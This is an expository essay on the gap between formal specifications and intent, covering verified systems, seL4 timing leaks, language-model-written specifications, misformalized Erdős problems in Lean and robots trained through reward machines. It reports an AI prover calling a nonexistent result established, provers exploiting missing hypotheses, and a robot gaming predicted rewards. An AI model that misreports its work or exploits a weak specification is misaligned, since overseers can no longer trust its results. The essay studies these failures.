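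None of the bugs in the verified systems was in the protocols, the rules that keep the servers consistent. In a year of bug reports for four unverified systems, Fonseca and colleagues counted 12 protocol bugs. They caution against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems were larger and had far more users. But the proofs seem to have worked for the part of each system that they covered.

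Most of the shim-layer bugs came from false assumptions about the environment. Chapar's algorithms assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by a method that can lose or duplicate messages. Its proof therefore did not cover those failures.

One crash in Verdi involved the same gap as the sorting example. When a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the leading server tried to list every request that server had missed and ran out of stack memory, the space a program uses to keep track of unfinished function calls. The failed function was part of the verified code, but the proof did not cover memory use.

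The other specification bug was in IronFleet. A client that gets no reply sends its request again. If the server doesn't recognise the duplicate, a request to add 1 to a counter may add 2. IronFleet's servers did recognise duplicates, but the specification didn't require it. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines of code, and the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the omission, that their definition of correctness didn't include handling duplicates, and that the application could do it instead. They added a comment to the code to make this clear. Someone building on IronFleet could easily have assumed that "proved correct" covered duplicates.

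### Adding time to a proof of confidentiality

Work on the seL4 operating-system kernel is a good test of vocabulary expansion because researchers knew what its specification left out and spent years adding it. A kernel is the core program that controls what a computer's other programs may do. seL4's developers proved that it can keep programs from reading or changing each other's data without permission.

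Suppose program A holds a secret that program B must not learn. The proof of confidentiality compares two runs of the computer that differ only in the secret. Write *s* ≈ *t* if B's memory and everything else B can read are the same in states *s* and *t*. In simplified form, the theorem is

if *s* ≈ *t*, then step(*s*) ≈ step(*t*)

where step(*s*) is the state after one more step. If the two runs look the same to B at the start, they look the same at every later step.

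A processor also has state that programs can't read directly, including caches of recently used data. A program runs faster when the data it needs is in the caches. If A and B take turns on one processor, A's activity can affect what is in the caches when B runs, and so how long B takes. B might need 1.0 milliseconds in one run and 1.3 in the other, although the two runs match in everything that ≈ compares. As *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) points out, the seL4 proofs had no concept of time and so could not rule out leaks through timing.

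The people who wrote seL4's specification knew that it didn't cover leaks through timing. Butler Lampson had described in 1973 how programs can leak information through unintended channels, and according to *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023), seL4's confidentiality proofs explicitly exclude timing.

*Time Protection* (Ge, 2018) describes a remedy and its implementation in seL4. The kernel divides hardware that several programs can use at the same time, such as a large cache, and gives each program its own part. It clears the rest of the hidden state whenever it switches from one program to another. Because clearing takes longer after some kinds of activity than others, the kernel then waits until a fixed time before starting the next program. Programs that must be isolated from each other also get separate copies of the kernel, since the kernel's code and data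 occupy the caches too.

The kernel can do this only if the processor allows it. Researchers therefore ask for a hardware–software contract, in which the manufacturer guarantees that software can divide or clear every piece of hidden state that affects timing. With this contract, the proof doesn't need to include how long any instruction takes. Let *m* be the hidden state that can affect B, and let *f*(*m*) be the time B's next instruction takes. If the kernel keeps *m* the same in both runs, *f*(*m*) is also the same, even though *f* is unknown.

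A single abstract symbol, *m*, can cover every cache and similar component in a processor, including ones the specifier has never heard of. The specifier is therefore much better off than someone who has to list the ways a robot could damage a room, but still depends on the manufacturer's list being complete. If a processor has hidden state that software can neither divide nor clear, the theorem doesn't apply to it.

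The protection also reduces performance. Each program gets less of the cache and starts its turn with some hardware state cleared. Suppose switching programs takes between 10 and 40 microseconds, depending on what the last program did. The kernel must always take 40, which is about 4% of the processor's time if each turn lasts a millisecond. The 2023 proof work relies on fixed turns in strict rotation, so the processor sits idle if a program has nothing to do. The kernel can't give that time to another program without revealing that the first one was idle.

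Some leaks remain outside the expanded specification. A program's own algorithm may take longer for some secrets than for others, and the kernel can't correct that by managing caches. Programs running on different cores can slow each other down by competing for access to memory. Power consumption and heat can also depend on what a processor is doing. Specifying each of these leaks would require more symbols, and probably more guarantees from the hardware.

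### Specifications written by language models

Until recently, proofs took so much work to write that only a few valuable programs, such as the operating system kernel seL4, were formally verified. Language models have changed this quickly. Bursuc and colleagues gave nine models specifications and asked them to write a program for each, with a proof that the program met the specification. The share of tasks solved by at least one model was 82% in the verification language Dafny, 44% in Verus, which verifies Rust programs, and 27% in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics.

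A harder test came in May 2026 from Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriContest*, with 1,006 problems from programming competitions. The best model was GPT-5.5. Its success rates on a single attempt were:

| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Write the program from a description in English | 97.5% |
| Write the specification from the same description | 57.2% |
| Prove that a given program meets a given specification | 13.8% |
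| Do all three from the description | 6.8% |

By October the proofs were no longer an obstacle. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) translated the programs and specifications into Lean and had Claude Opus 5.5 write the proofs. It proved all 1,325 theorems, covering every problem in the version they used, in about 35 hours and at a median cost of $1.20 per proof. Opus 5.5 worked in Lean instead of Verus and could revise a proof after an error, whereas GPT-5.5 had a single attempt. The change of language doesn't explain the result, however, because Opus 5.5 solved all but one of the 50 problems with the longest proofs when it was given the original Verus task.

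When proofs take little effort to produce, the quality of specifications matters more. In *Spec-Harness*, Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026) examined 14,936 Java program specifications that had passed a verifier, about 95% of them written by language models. They found that 22.7% had no postcondition. Only 35.6% accepted at least three quarters of the correct outputs tested and rejected at least three quarters of the wrong ones.

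One example in the study is a routine that swaps the case of a letter, so that "b" becomes "B". The model wrote a postcondition that required only that a lowercase letter become some capital letter, so a routine that turned every "b" into "Q" would have met it. The postcondition also allowed any output when the input was a capital letter. The precondition was too strict, because it excluded characters such as "+" that the routine handles correctly. Most of the models in this part of the study are no longer current, so newer ones may do better.

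A high pass rate can therefore mean very little. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) ran an existing method for producing verified code with Claude Opus 4.7. On one set of problems, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those had no postcondition. Vempaty and colleagues don't blame the model, since the method's prompt contained an example without one. They also built a system that always ties the proof to a separate specification, but 11.5% of the verified programs still failed hidden tests on one benchmark and 14.8% on another. If a specification for finding the largest number in a list requires only that the result be at least zero, a program that always returns 0 satisfies it.

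### Checking the specification

Researchers use mutation testing to find weak specifications. They insert a fault into a program and check whether it still passes verification, much as Fonseca and colleagues did when they disabled IronFleet's handling of duplicates. Amaral (2025), in *MutDafny*, automated this for Dafny with 40 kinds of fault and applied it to 794 programs. Inspecting some of the undetected faults by hand revealed five weak specifications, or one for every 241 lines of code. An undetected fault doesn't always indicate a weak specification, because some changes don't affect what a program does, so a person still has to inspect the undetected faults.

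Another method tests the postcondition on wrong outputs without changing the program. Xie and colleagues used it on their own benchmark, whose specifications experts had already reviewed. It exposed 60 incomplete postconditions among the 854 they could convert into runnable code. In one problem, the program must return the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 for both if the number is absent. The original postcondition also accepted −9 and −8, because it did not require each answer to be −1 or a valid position.

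Sample inputs can show that a condition is too strict as well as too weak. Misu and colleagues found an extreme case in Houdini, an older tool that fills in templates instead of using a language model. On one benchmark, 94% of its specifications passed the verifier. But across both benchmarks, about nine in ten of those with a postcondition had a precondition that excluded every valid input, which testing a single valid input would have revealed.

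A specification can also be checked against one written independently. For preconditions, Xie and colleagues tried to prove that the model's version and an expert's version each imply the other. Disagreement between independent reviewers can help reveal incomplete specifications. Two experts separately judged the 152 postconditions that could not be run on test outputs. They disagreed about 21, including 10 of the 13 that turned out to be incomplete. In all, the benchmark's checks led to corrections in 132 of its 1,006 specifications, which suggests that expert review alone is not enough even for short, well-defined problems.

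Models write better specifications when they are given the results of such checks. Misu and colleagues let three coding agents see how their specifications performed on sample inputs and wrong outputs. The share of tasks with an adequate postcondition rose by 3 to 16 percentage points, measured on a separate set of samples. The gain was statistically clear for Codex on both benchmarks and for Claude Code on one. But stronger postconditions are harder to prove. On one benchmark, the share of tasks where Claude Code's specifications passed the verifier fell from 68% to 45%.

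These methods are good at finding weak formulas, but they vary only the program's inputs and outputs. A tester could try thousands of wrong outputs on the sorting routine without discovering that it takes 77 years to finish. VeriContest contains a milder example. Its programs must finish each test within a second, but the formal specification doesn't include this limit. Timeouts were negligible when Claude Opus 4.7 wrote programs from the English description alone, but when it also received the formal specification, its programs exceeded the limit on 42 of the 1,006 problems. Xie and colleagues suggest that models turn phrases such as "for every" and "there exists" directly into code that checks every possibility.

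### Guarantees for AI systems

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed extending this kind of assurance from programs to the behaviour of AI systems. They define a guaranteed safe AI system as one that comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three components. A *world model* describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces evidence that the system meets the specification according to the model. For the delivery robot, the guarantee might be that the chance of hitting a person is below one in a million per trip.

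The obvious objection is that the specification will leave out something important, as the delivery robot's specification left out the vase. The world model can also be wrong, like Chapar's assumption about its network. A published guarantee may then make matters worse if people rely on it for things it doesn't cover.

Under the proposal, a world model doesn't need to be complete. How much detail it needs depends on the specification and on where the system will operate. It should include every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, allow for more outcomes than can really happen. If the robot's model can't predict which way a child will run, it can allow for every direction, and the guarantee will still hold.

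The proposal deals well with uncertainty about things the specification mentions. It does much less about omissions, because the specification determines which effects count as relevant. If no requirement mentions vases, the model may leave them out too, even if it allows for every possible movement of a child. The proposal is therefore most convincing for systems with a narrow job, where experts can agree on the few outcomes that matter. seL4 shows that such guarantees are possible, and that repairing a single omission can take a lot of work.

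By late 2026 the verifier was the most advanced of the three components, at least for software, as the VeriContest proofs show. The world model was much less developed. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents should learn models that a computer can also analyse formally. An agent would build a symbolic description of its surroundings as it learned, and use it to detect and correct departures from its specification. The paper cites early results for parts of this approach, such as learning a model while measuring how much error its simplifications introduce, but presents the full approach as a vision for future research.

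*Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of the field, concludes that the safety of a world model can't be inferred from its predictive accuracy alone, because errors can also enter through a system's observations, its memory, or how it evaluates plans or carries them out.

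## Theorem provers that prove the statement as written

Mathematicians can now give a computer an open problem and get back a proof that another program has checked step by step. The check covers the proof but not the statement, which somebody first has to translate from English into code. A translation that doesn't match what the problem's author meant is called a *misformalization*, the mathematical counterpart of a weak software specification. A prover accepts any valid proof of the translated statement, including one that exists only because of a mistake in the wording.

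### What Lean checks

Most of this work uses Lean, a proof assistant in which definitions, statements and proofs are all code. Here is the statement of a small theorem:

`theorem even_sq (n : ℕ) (h : Even n) : Even (n ^ 2)`

The part before the last colon lists the assumptions that *n* is a natural number and that *n* is even. The part after it is the conclusion that *n*² is even.

To prove this, the author writes a series of commands, and after each one Lean shows which goals remain. The first command might use the definition of "even" to write *n* as *k* + *k*. The goal is then to write *n*² as some number added to itself. The author proposes 2*k*², which leaves the equation (*k* + *k*)² = 2*k*² + 2*k*². A command for routine algebra proves it. A small program called the kernel then checks the complete proof against the axioms. Authors can temporarily fill a gap with the placeholder `sorry`,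 but a finished proof does not contain it.

This check catches mistakes that are easy to miss in English. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026), Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues looked at failed attempts by AlphaProof Nexus, the system they built at Google DeepMind. The system often moved the whole difficulty of a problem into one helper statement marked `sorry`. Sometimes it described that statement as an established result when no such result existed.

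Lean cannot compare the statement with the English sentence it formalizes. Every symbol means what Lean's libraries define it to mean, which may not be what a mathematician expects. Subtraction of natural numbers, for example, stops at zero, so 2 − 5 = 0. Someone who forgets this might try to prove that (*a* − *b*) + *b* = *a* for all natural numbers, which is false in Lean because (2 − 5) + 5 = 5.

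### Erdős problem 124

One night in November 2025, Boris Alexeev gave several open problems to Aristotle, a theorem prover made by the company Harmonic. By morning it had solved one, as Alexeev recounts in *Formalization of Erdős problems*. It was number 124 on the mathematician Thomas Bloom's website of problems posed by Paul Erdős.

The problem starts with a few whole numbers, all at least 3, called bases. Take 3, 4 and 7, and list the powers of each:

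- 1, 3, 9, 27, …
- 1, 4, 16, 64, …
- 1, 7, 49, 343, …

Is every sufficiently large whole number a sum of entries from these lists, if each entry may appear only once? For example, 14 = 9 + 4 + 1. Erdős asked whether the answer is yes whenever the bases *d*₁, …, *d*ᵣ satisfy

1/(*d*₁ − 1) + … + 1/(*d*ᵣ − 1) ≥ 1

The bases 3, 4 and 7 just meet this condition, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1.

There is a short proof that the answer is yes. Let *x* be any entry. For each base *d*, the powers of *d* below *x* add up to at least (*x* − 1)/(*d* − 1). By the condition on the bases, all the entries below *x* then add up to at least *x* − 1, which is enough to prevent gaps. In the example, sums of the entries 1, 1, 1, 3, 4 and 7 make every number up to their total, 17. Adding the next entry, 9, extends the range to 26, adding 16 extends it to 42, and so on.

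The hard version excludes 1, the zeroth power of every base, from the lists. In 1996, Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li asked about lists that start at a higher power, *d*ᵏ for any *k* ≥ 1, with bases that have no common factor. If every base were a multiple of 3, every sum would be too. Without the three 1s, the entries below *x* are only certain to add up to at least *x* − 4, so the short proof fails. The numbers 5 and 8 are no longer sums of entries, and the question is whether such gaps eventually stop.

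Aristotle proved the version with the 1s, which Erdős had described as open in two collections published in 1997. In a discussion among Lean users, archived as *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Zulip Chat Archive, 2025), Bloom accepted the proof as a correct solution to a problem Erdős had posed, but put the difficulty at the level of a mathematics competition. He doubted that anyone had thought seriously about the problem in the decades since, and said he had not tried it himself. He also suggested that Erdős might have meant the hard version and miswritten it, though he called this speculation.

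Alexeev thinks the proof is beautiful as well as simple, but he agrees that Erdős probably intended a different formulation. In December 2025 he wrote that the 1996 version appeared to still be open.

Aristotle worked from a Lean statement in Formal Conjectures, a public repository of mathematical problems written in Lean. According to the paper that describes the repository, *Formal Conjectures* (2026), this statement also initially included an unintended extra hypothesis. An extra hypothesis narrows a theorem because the conclusion has to hold in fewer cases. Luckily, Aristotle's proof never used the hypothesis, so the proof works without it. This is unrelated to whether Erdős meant to allow the 1s.

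### Three readings of "positive density"

Tsoukalas and colleagues ran AlphaProof Nexus on all 353 Lean statements of Erdős problems then in the repository. In their system, a language model edits a partial proof, reads Lean's error messages and tries again. It can also pass smaller goals to AlphaProof, a specialized prover. The system solved 9 of the 353, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each. Two of its successes involved an ambiguous word.

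The density of a set is roughly the share of whole numbers that belong to it. If the share among the first *N* numbers approaches a limit as *N* grows, that limit is the *natural density*. But some sets have no such limit. Numbers that begin with the digit 1 make up 56% of the numbers up to 1,999 but only 11% of those up to 9,999, and the share keeps rising and falling between these levels as *N* grows. The *upper density* is the limit of the peaks, here 5/9, and the *lower density* is the limit of the troughs, here 1/9.

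Problem 125 is whether the set of sums of distinct powers of 3 and distinct powers of 4, with the 1s allowed, has positive density. The bases 3 and 4 don't meet the condition in problem 124, because 1/2 + 1/3 is less than 1, and the set has gaps. The powers of 3 below 243 add up to 121 and the powers of 4 below 256 add up to 85, so no sum lies from 207 to 242. Similar gaps appear wherever a power of 3 is close to a power of 4.

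AlphaProof Nexus first solved the problem taking "density" to mean natural density. After the wording changed to "lower density", the system solved that version too, proving that the lower density is zero. Mathematicians had already been working on the lower density. A copy of the problem's entry from January 2026, in *Open-access mathematical research insights*, credits Hasler and Melfi with showing that the lower density is at most about 0.696.

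The answer to problem 741 depends on how one reads it. Suppose *A* is a set of whole numbers, and the sums of two members of *A* have positive density. Can one always split *A* into two parts so that the sums within each part also have positive density?

| Reading of "density" | Answer |
|---|---|
| Natural | No |
| Upper | Yes |
| Lower | Open when Adamczewski and Bloom reviewed the result |

The review is by Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*. The repository's entry, Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 741*, calls the natural-density reading "literal". In a sense it is, but that reading makes the problem depend on a technicality. The "yes" for upper density also applies to the counterexample, so that set can be split into two parts whose sums both have positive upper density. The split fails the literal test only because the density of at least one of the two sets of sums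 never converges to a limit. Erdős may not have cared whether those limits exist.

A problem's intended meaning is easier to establish when its author is alive. Problem 57 on Ben Green's list of open problems is to determine whether two particular spaces of functions are the same. AlphaProof Nexus solved it for real-valued functions, but Green then told the researchers that he had meant complex-valued ones. The system couldn't immediately solve that version, but a numerical search suggested a counterexample on a group with three elements. The researchers wrote the counterexample out in Lean, and the system proved that it works.

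### What human review added

Experts on the AlphaProof Nexus team checked each of the nine solved statements against the original conjecture. Adamczewski and Bloom looked at something else, which was how much of each problem the result settles:

| Erdős problem | Statements solved | What they settle |
|---|---|---|
| 125, 152 and 846 | 3 | The problem |
| 26 | 1 | More than the problem, by disproving a weaker variant |
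| 741 | 2 | One part outright, and the other under two of three readings |
| 12 | 2 | Two of its three parts |
| 138 | 1 | A variant that Erdős also posed |

Problems 12 and 138 therefore remained open. This wasn't an error in Lean, or necessarily in the statements, because the repository deliberately includes variants and separate parts. But the 9 in "9 of 353" is the number of statements, which a reader could easily mistake for the number of problems.

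Tsoukalas and colleagues also had the language model Gemini translate 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences into Lean. AlphaProof Nexus proved 44 that human reviewers judged to be correctly stated and previously unproved. Adamczewski (2026) then gave the same 492 statements to newer general-purpose models with simple tools in *OEIS Open*. Claude Opus 4.8 proved or disproved 147 of them with a budget of $50 per conjecture.

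Adamczewski did not recheck the statements. *OEIS Open* acknowledges that some are probably misformalized, and that these are likely to be easier to settle than correct ones. The 147 results are all theorems, but some may not answer the question the encyclopedia's contributors asked. Conjectures about integer sequences carry less of this risk than most mathematics because they mainly involve whole numbers and elementary operations.

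### The 291 corrected statements

Formal Conjectures contains 7,559 statements, of which 1,642 are open conjectures, 2,923 are solved problems and 2,994 are supporting statements, such as tests. Its contributors have corrected 291 misformalizations, which the paper sorts by where the mistake began. At the *translation* level, the English was clear but the Lean was wrong. At the *underspecified* level, the English left out something that an expert would supply. At the *source* level, the author of the English statement wrote something other than what they meant.

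| Level | Type | Corrected | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Syntactic | 9 (3%) | A misplaced bracket changes what a limit applies to |
| Translation | Semantic | 103 (35%) | A definition of "odd coefficients" that no polynomial meets |
| Translation | Misrepresentation | 140 (48%) | The Lean version omits a hypothesis that the English includes |
| Underspecified | Implicit convention | 23 (8%) | Green's problem 58 means "for sufficiently large numbers" but doesn't say so |
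| Source | Reporting | 15 (5%) | "At most" in a 1968 paper is missing from a 1969 version of the problem |
| Source | Mathematical | 1 (0.3%) | Erdős problem 728 omits an upper bound, and is trivial without it |

The translation level accounts for 252 of the 291 (87%), partly because contributors can correct their own Lean code more easily than they can work out what a mathematician who has died meant.

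The "odd coefficients" example shows how small a translation mistake can be. The coefficients of 3*x*² + 5*x* + 1 are 3, 5 and 1, all odd. A contributor defined the property by requiring the coefficient of *x*ⁱ to be odd for every natural number *i*. But Lean also assigns this polynomial an *x*³ coefficient of 0, which is even. Every polynomial has coefficients of 0 above its degree (its highest power of *x*), so no polynomial had the property. Any theorem of the form "every polynomial with odd coefficients is …" was then automatically true, much as a controller can satisfy a rule by ensuring that the rule's condition never holds. The correction restricts *i* to values up to the degree.

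Nearly all of these types are formula errors. In the syntactic and misrepresentation cases, the contributor had the right symbols but combined them wrongly. When a convention is left unstated, the missing condition is usually one that Lean can express, such as "for sufficiently large *N*". The semantic errors are harder to classify. In a conjecture that uses it, "has odd coefficients" is a symbol with the wrong truth value, which resembles a labelling error. But the symbol's definition is itself a formula built from simpler symbols, and the mistake is in that formula.

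Vocabulary gaps are rarer among the corrections because they usually stop the translation. Lean rejects a statement that uses an undefined term, whereas a robot's planner will run a formula that doesn't mention vases. In the Zulip discussion, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gave the example of the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, which equates two quantities attached to an elliptic curve. Lean's main mathematical library, Mathlib, had elliptic curves at the time but neither of the two quantities, so nobody could state the conjecture without defining them first. The repository has 251 files of definitions and results that Mathlib lacks.

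A gap in the library can still go unnoticed if an existing definition looks close enough. Erdős problem 274 asks about dividing a group (a set with an operation such as addition) into non-overlapping pieces of different sizes. The contributor used Mathlib's definition of a partition. For the subgroups involved, this required only that the pieces *generate* the whole group, meaning that combining their elements can produce every element of the group. It did not require every element to lie in one of the pieces. The fix was to add a new definition, a simple case of vocabulary expansion.

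Lean also has no way to state that a problem is worth solving. Someone who poses an open problem usually hopes that it isn't trivial, and Bloom's reservations about problem 124 are mostly about this. The only way to express that hope in Lean is to find the easy argument and then add a condition that rules it out. For problem 728, this meant adding the missing upper bound.

### Tests, reviewers and provers

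The repository guards against bad definitions mainly by testing them. Its 2,144 test statements and 608 statements that establish basic facts about new definitions make up 36% of the total. A sensible test for "odd coefficients" would be to prove that *x* + 1 has the property, and anyone who tried would have discovered the mistake at once. Tsoukalas and colleagues likewise required their system to prove that each formal sequence began with the right terms before it attempted the conjecture.

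Tests are less useful for checking the conjecture that uses the definitions. A sequence can have all the right terms while the claim about it has "for every" and "there exists" in the wrong order. Tests also can't settle which of several sensible definitions an author wanted. For example, natural, upper and lower density all pass the test that the even numbers have density 1/2.

Expert review can catch both kinds of mistake, though not reliably. People who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution, and outside experts audited the first set of problems before its release in May 2025. A later audit of 100 statements, drawn at random from those not marked as open conjectures, still found 14 unfaithful. Seven had shifted slightly in meaning without becoming easier, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended. *Formal Conjectures* treats 14% as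 a lower bound. This audit is a better guide to the error rate than the 291 corrections, which include only mistakes that somebody noticed and fixed.

Reviewers also compare the Lean statement with a text, which may itself be wrong. A faithful translation of Erdős's 1997 wording would still allow the 1s. Translating can expose such problems because Lean requires every assumption to be explicit. In *AI4SLT*, Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026) found implicit assumptions and missing details in standard textbooks when they formalized statistical learning theory in Lean.

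Theorem provers are the most distinctive safeguard. AlphaProof regularly tries to prove and disprove statements across the repository, and most of its successes turn out, on inspection, to come from misformalizations. Alexeev had the same experience with Aristotle. In 1994, Ahlswede and Khachatrian had found a counterexample to Erdős problem 56 with a parameter equal to 212. When Alexeev tried to formalize their proof, Aristotle found a counterexample with parameters as small as 2, which revealed that the statement lacked a hypothesis. In problem 480, somebody had written *m* ≠ 0 instead of *n* ≠ 0, and Aristotle found a counterexample that exploited the error. This worked partly because Mathlib assigns values to expressions that ordinary mathematics leaves undefined, such as division by zero.

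This method works like inserting faults into verified software, except that the prover searches for the weakness by itself. It finds mistakes that make a statement easy to prove or disprove. It is much less likely to expose a statement that is wrong but just as hard as the right one, like seven of the 14 in the audit. It also doesn't show whether a proof answers the intended question, so the repository's maintainers inspect every solution to an open conjecture by hand.

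It also helps if the statement exists before the proof, because a solver who writes both might choose a convenient wording without realizing it. In 2026, mathematicians used statements already in the repository to confirm a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about polynomial maps. OpenAI did the same for its proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down when an external force acts on the fluid. Its Lean statement differs from the repository's only in technical details such as names and notation. Using an existing statement rules out the solver adjusting the wording to fit the proof, though the repository's wording could still be wrong.

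### Why mistakes surface sooner than in robotics

A planner that breaks a vase to save time and a prover that exploits a missing hypothesis are doing much the same thing. A mathematician is more likely to notice the problem, partly because an unexpectedly easy solution is suspicious. When a counterexample shrinks from 212 to 2, an expert knows that something is wrong. But when a robot reaches the door sooner than expected, it seems to be working well unless someone sees the broken vase.

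A prover's output also lists every fact the proof relies on, so a reader can find the step that uses *n* = 0 and trace it back to the statement. The log of a robot's route, by contrast, contains only the features its designers chose to record, and a feature missing from the specification may well be missing from the log too.

Mistakes in mathematics are also quick and safe to find and repair. Alexeev found several in runs that took a few hours and did no damage, and he could correct a statement and start again. The fault in Cruise's collision software was found only after a car had dragged a woman along the road. Engineers can search for such failures more safely in a simulator, but only within the limits of its model of the world. A prover works directly on mathematical objects as Lean defines them, so it can't misread a sensor or leave out part of its surroundings.

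As provers improve, a surprising proof may become weaker evidence that the formal statement is wrong. In 2025, a quick proof of a problem open for decades was a good reason to reread the statement. AlphaProof Nexus has since solved both parts of problem 12, which had been open for 56 years, and the experts who checked the Lean found that it matched what Erdős had asked.

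## Robots whose propositions are judged by neural networks

Unlike a theorem prover, a robot must turn sensor readings into propositions before it can follow a rule about boxes and doors. Engineers used to write a separate test for each proposition, such as the warehouse robot's distance threshold and database look-up. Many researchers now use neural networks, which need only an image and a question such as "Is the drawer open?" They can then add a proposition to a specification by writing a sentence instead of new code. But the network's answers can be wrong, and a robot trained on them can learn behaviour that makes them wrong more often.

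### Reward machines

A reward machine is a finite-state automaton that turns labels into rewards. If the machine is in state *u* and the robot's surroundings are in state *s*, the machine reads the label *L*(*s*), moves to the state δᵤ(*u*, *L*(*s*)) and outputs the reward δᵣ(*u*, *L*(*s*)).

Olivieri and colleagues use the example of a robot that has to pick up a box and then deliver it. A simple machine for this task needs two propositions, *holding* (the robot has the box) and *at_door* (the robot is at the delivery point).

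| Machine state | Moves on when | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch (start) | *holding* is true | Deliver | 0 |
| Deliver | *at_door* is true | Finished | 1 |

The machine's state serves as a memory. A picture of the robot at the door may not show whether it picked up the box earlier, but the machine is in "Deliver" only if *holding* has been true at some point. The learning algorithm receives this state along with the robot's observations, so the robot can learn to act differently before and after the pick-up.

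The machine's memory also preserves labelling mistakes. Suppose the labelling function wrongly outputs *holding* at step 3, when the gripper is only near the box. The machine moves to "Deliver" and stays there. The robot walks to the door empty-handed, *at_door* becomes true, and the machine gives the full reward. Requiring *holding* again at the door would help, because the labelling function would then have to be wrong twice. But the machine receives only labels, so no change to its rules can guarantee that the robot ever held the box.

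### Labels from a vision-language model

*RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026) uses a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, as the labelling function. A language model first writes the propositions and reward machines from descriptions of the tasks. The vision-language model then decides which propositions are true in each recorded image. The reward machine takes these labels as input and produces the rewards that train the robot's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. The open model Gemma 4 did both the writing and the labelling.

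In every test run, the propositions Gemma wrote covered everything the tasks required, and 114 of 120 machines built from them were equivalent to an expert's. But Parac and Ardon trained the robots with propositions and machines written by experts, so the robots' success rates don't measure the whole process from English to behaviour.

They tested three simulated settings: a grid of coloured shapes, a room of balls and boxes, and a robot arm with a drawer, a window, two lock buttons and a cube. The main comparisons used recorded behaviour, without further practice. One baseline imitated the recordings. The other two asked the vision-language model about the whole task, either how far it had progressed or whether it was complete. RM-VLM succeeded in at least 95% of attempts on every grid task and in 56% to 93% on the tasks in the room, where the best baseline result was 44%. These are the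 results for the robot arm:

| Task | Best baseline | RM-VLM | RM-VLM with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer and the window | 73% | 98% | 98% |
| Close both and lock them | 10% | 53% | 97% |
| Put the cube in the drawer | 6% | 87% | 86% |
| Put the cube in the drawer and open the window | 2% | 73% | 72% |

Asking about one condition at a time worked better than asking about the whole task. The weak result in the second row comes from the drawer and window labels. Closing and locking is the only one of the four tasks that requires detecting a closed drawer and window. Gemma was right about the locks and the cube in at least 97% of images, but it was right about whether the drawer was open in only 75% and whether the window was fully open in 59%. The window was fully open in 36% of the images, so always answering "no" would have been right 64% of the time.

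Poor labels don't fully explain the failure, because another learning algorithm reached 92% on that task with the same labels. That second algorithm did worse than the first on both cube tasks.

### Labels from a small set of examples

In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) train a neural network as their labelling function, using recordings in which every state already has correct labels. A hand-written program supplied those labels in their experiments, though people could do it instead. The robot then practises new tasks using only rewards calculated from the network's predictions.

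Li and colleagues also reward the robot for getting closer to the next condition, because a robot moving at random may never open a drawer or lift a box. A second set of networks estimates how close the robot is to making each proposition true and how close it is to making it false. For "A or B", the method uses the larger of the two estimates, and for "A and B" the smaller. With five propositions, ten estimates are enough to give a rough value for any reward machine.

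The rule for "and" can make a goal look closer than it is. If a red circle and a blue triangle are both one step away, "at something red" and "at a triangle" both look close, even if the only red triangle is on the far side of the grid. Parac and Ardon, who borrowed the rule, found that it sometimes gave misleading rewards.

On three of the four grid tasks, the method scored between 0.94 and 1.00 out of 1. On the fourth, the robot had to visit three triangles in order as often as it could, and it averaged 5.4 rounds. In a simulation with two drawers and three boxes, the robot learned to pick up all three boxes in a set order, although no recording showed it handling more than one. It averaged 0.61 out of 1 on finding and lifting a box that could be in a closed drawer. Without the extra rewards for progress, it learned none of the tasks in this simulation.

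The baselines learned from whole tasks instead of individual propositions and scored zero on everything in the drawer simulation. In one of them, a network predicted the reward for each task directly. The robot trained on its predictions earned a high predicted reward but almost no actual reward. Li and colleagues warn that their own method could have a similar mismatch, because the propositions can be ambiguous even if the formal language built on them is not.

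### How small errors add up

Even a low rate of labelling errors matters over a long task. Suppose a network judges at every step whether the task is done, and wrongly says "yes" 1% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false "done" in 200 steps is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

or 87%. An error rate of 0.1% lowers the chance to 18%. To keep it below 5%, the network could make no more than about one error in 3,900 judgements.

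Parac and Ardon measured a similar effect by flipping correct labels at random in one of the grid tasks, which has six objects to visit in a permitted order:

| Labels flipped | Episodes in which the machine's state was wrong | Success when the robot trusts every label | Success when it tracks probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 15% | 84% | 91% |
| 2% | 46% | 55% | 79% |
| 5% | 75% | 16% | 52% |

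In the last column, the robot keeps a probability for each machine state instead of committing to one. Andrew Li and others had applied this idea to reward machines in 2024. Parac and Ardon add knowledge about the environment, for example that a drawer must be unlocked before it can open, or that every coloured object on the grid also has a shape.

Suppose the task is to reach something red, and the vision-language model detects a true proposition 90% of the time and reports a false one 5% of the time. If the model reports "red" but no shape, the report is probably a mistake, and the method gives a 6% probability that the robot has reached its goal. If the model reports both "red" and "circle", that probability rises to 84%.

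On the robot arm, this raised success at opening the drawer and window from 59% to 98%, and at closing and locking them from 16% to 53%. A simpler version modelled on the 2024 work, without the added knowledge, did no better than trusting every label. Both weaker methods also used reward machines with fewer states, so the added knowledge may not account for all of the improvement.

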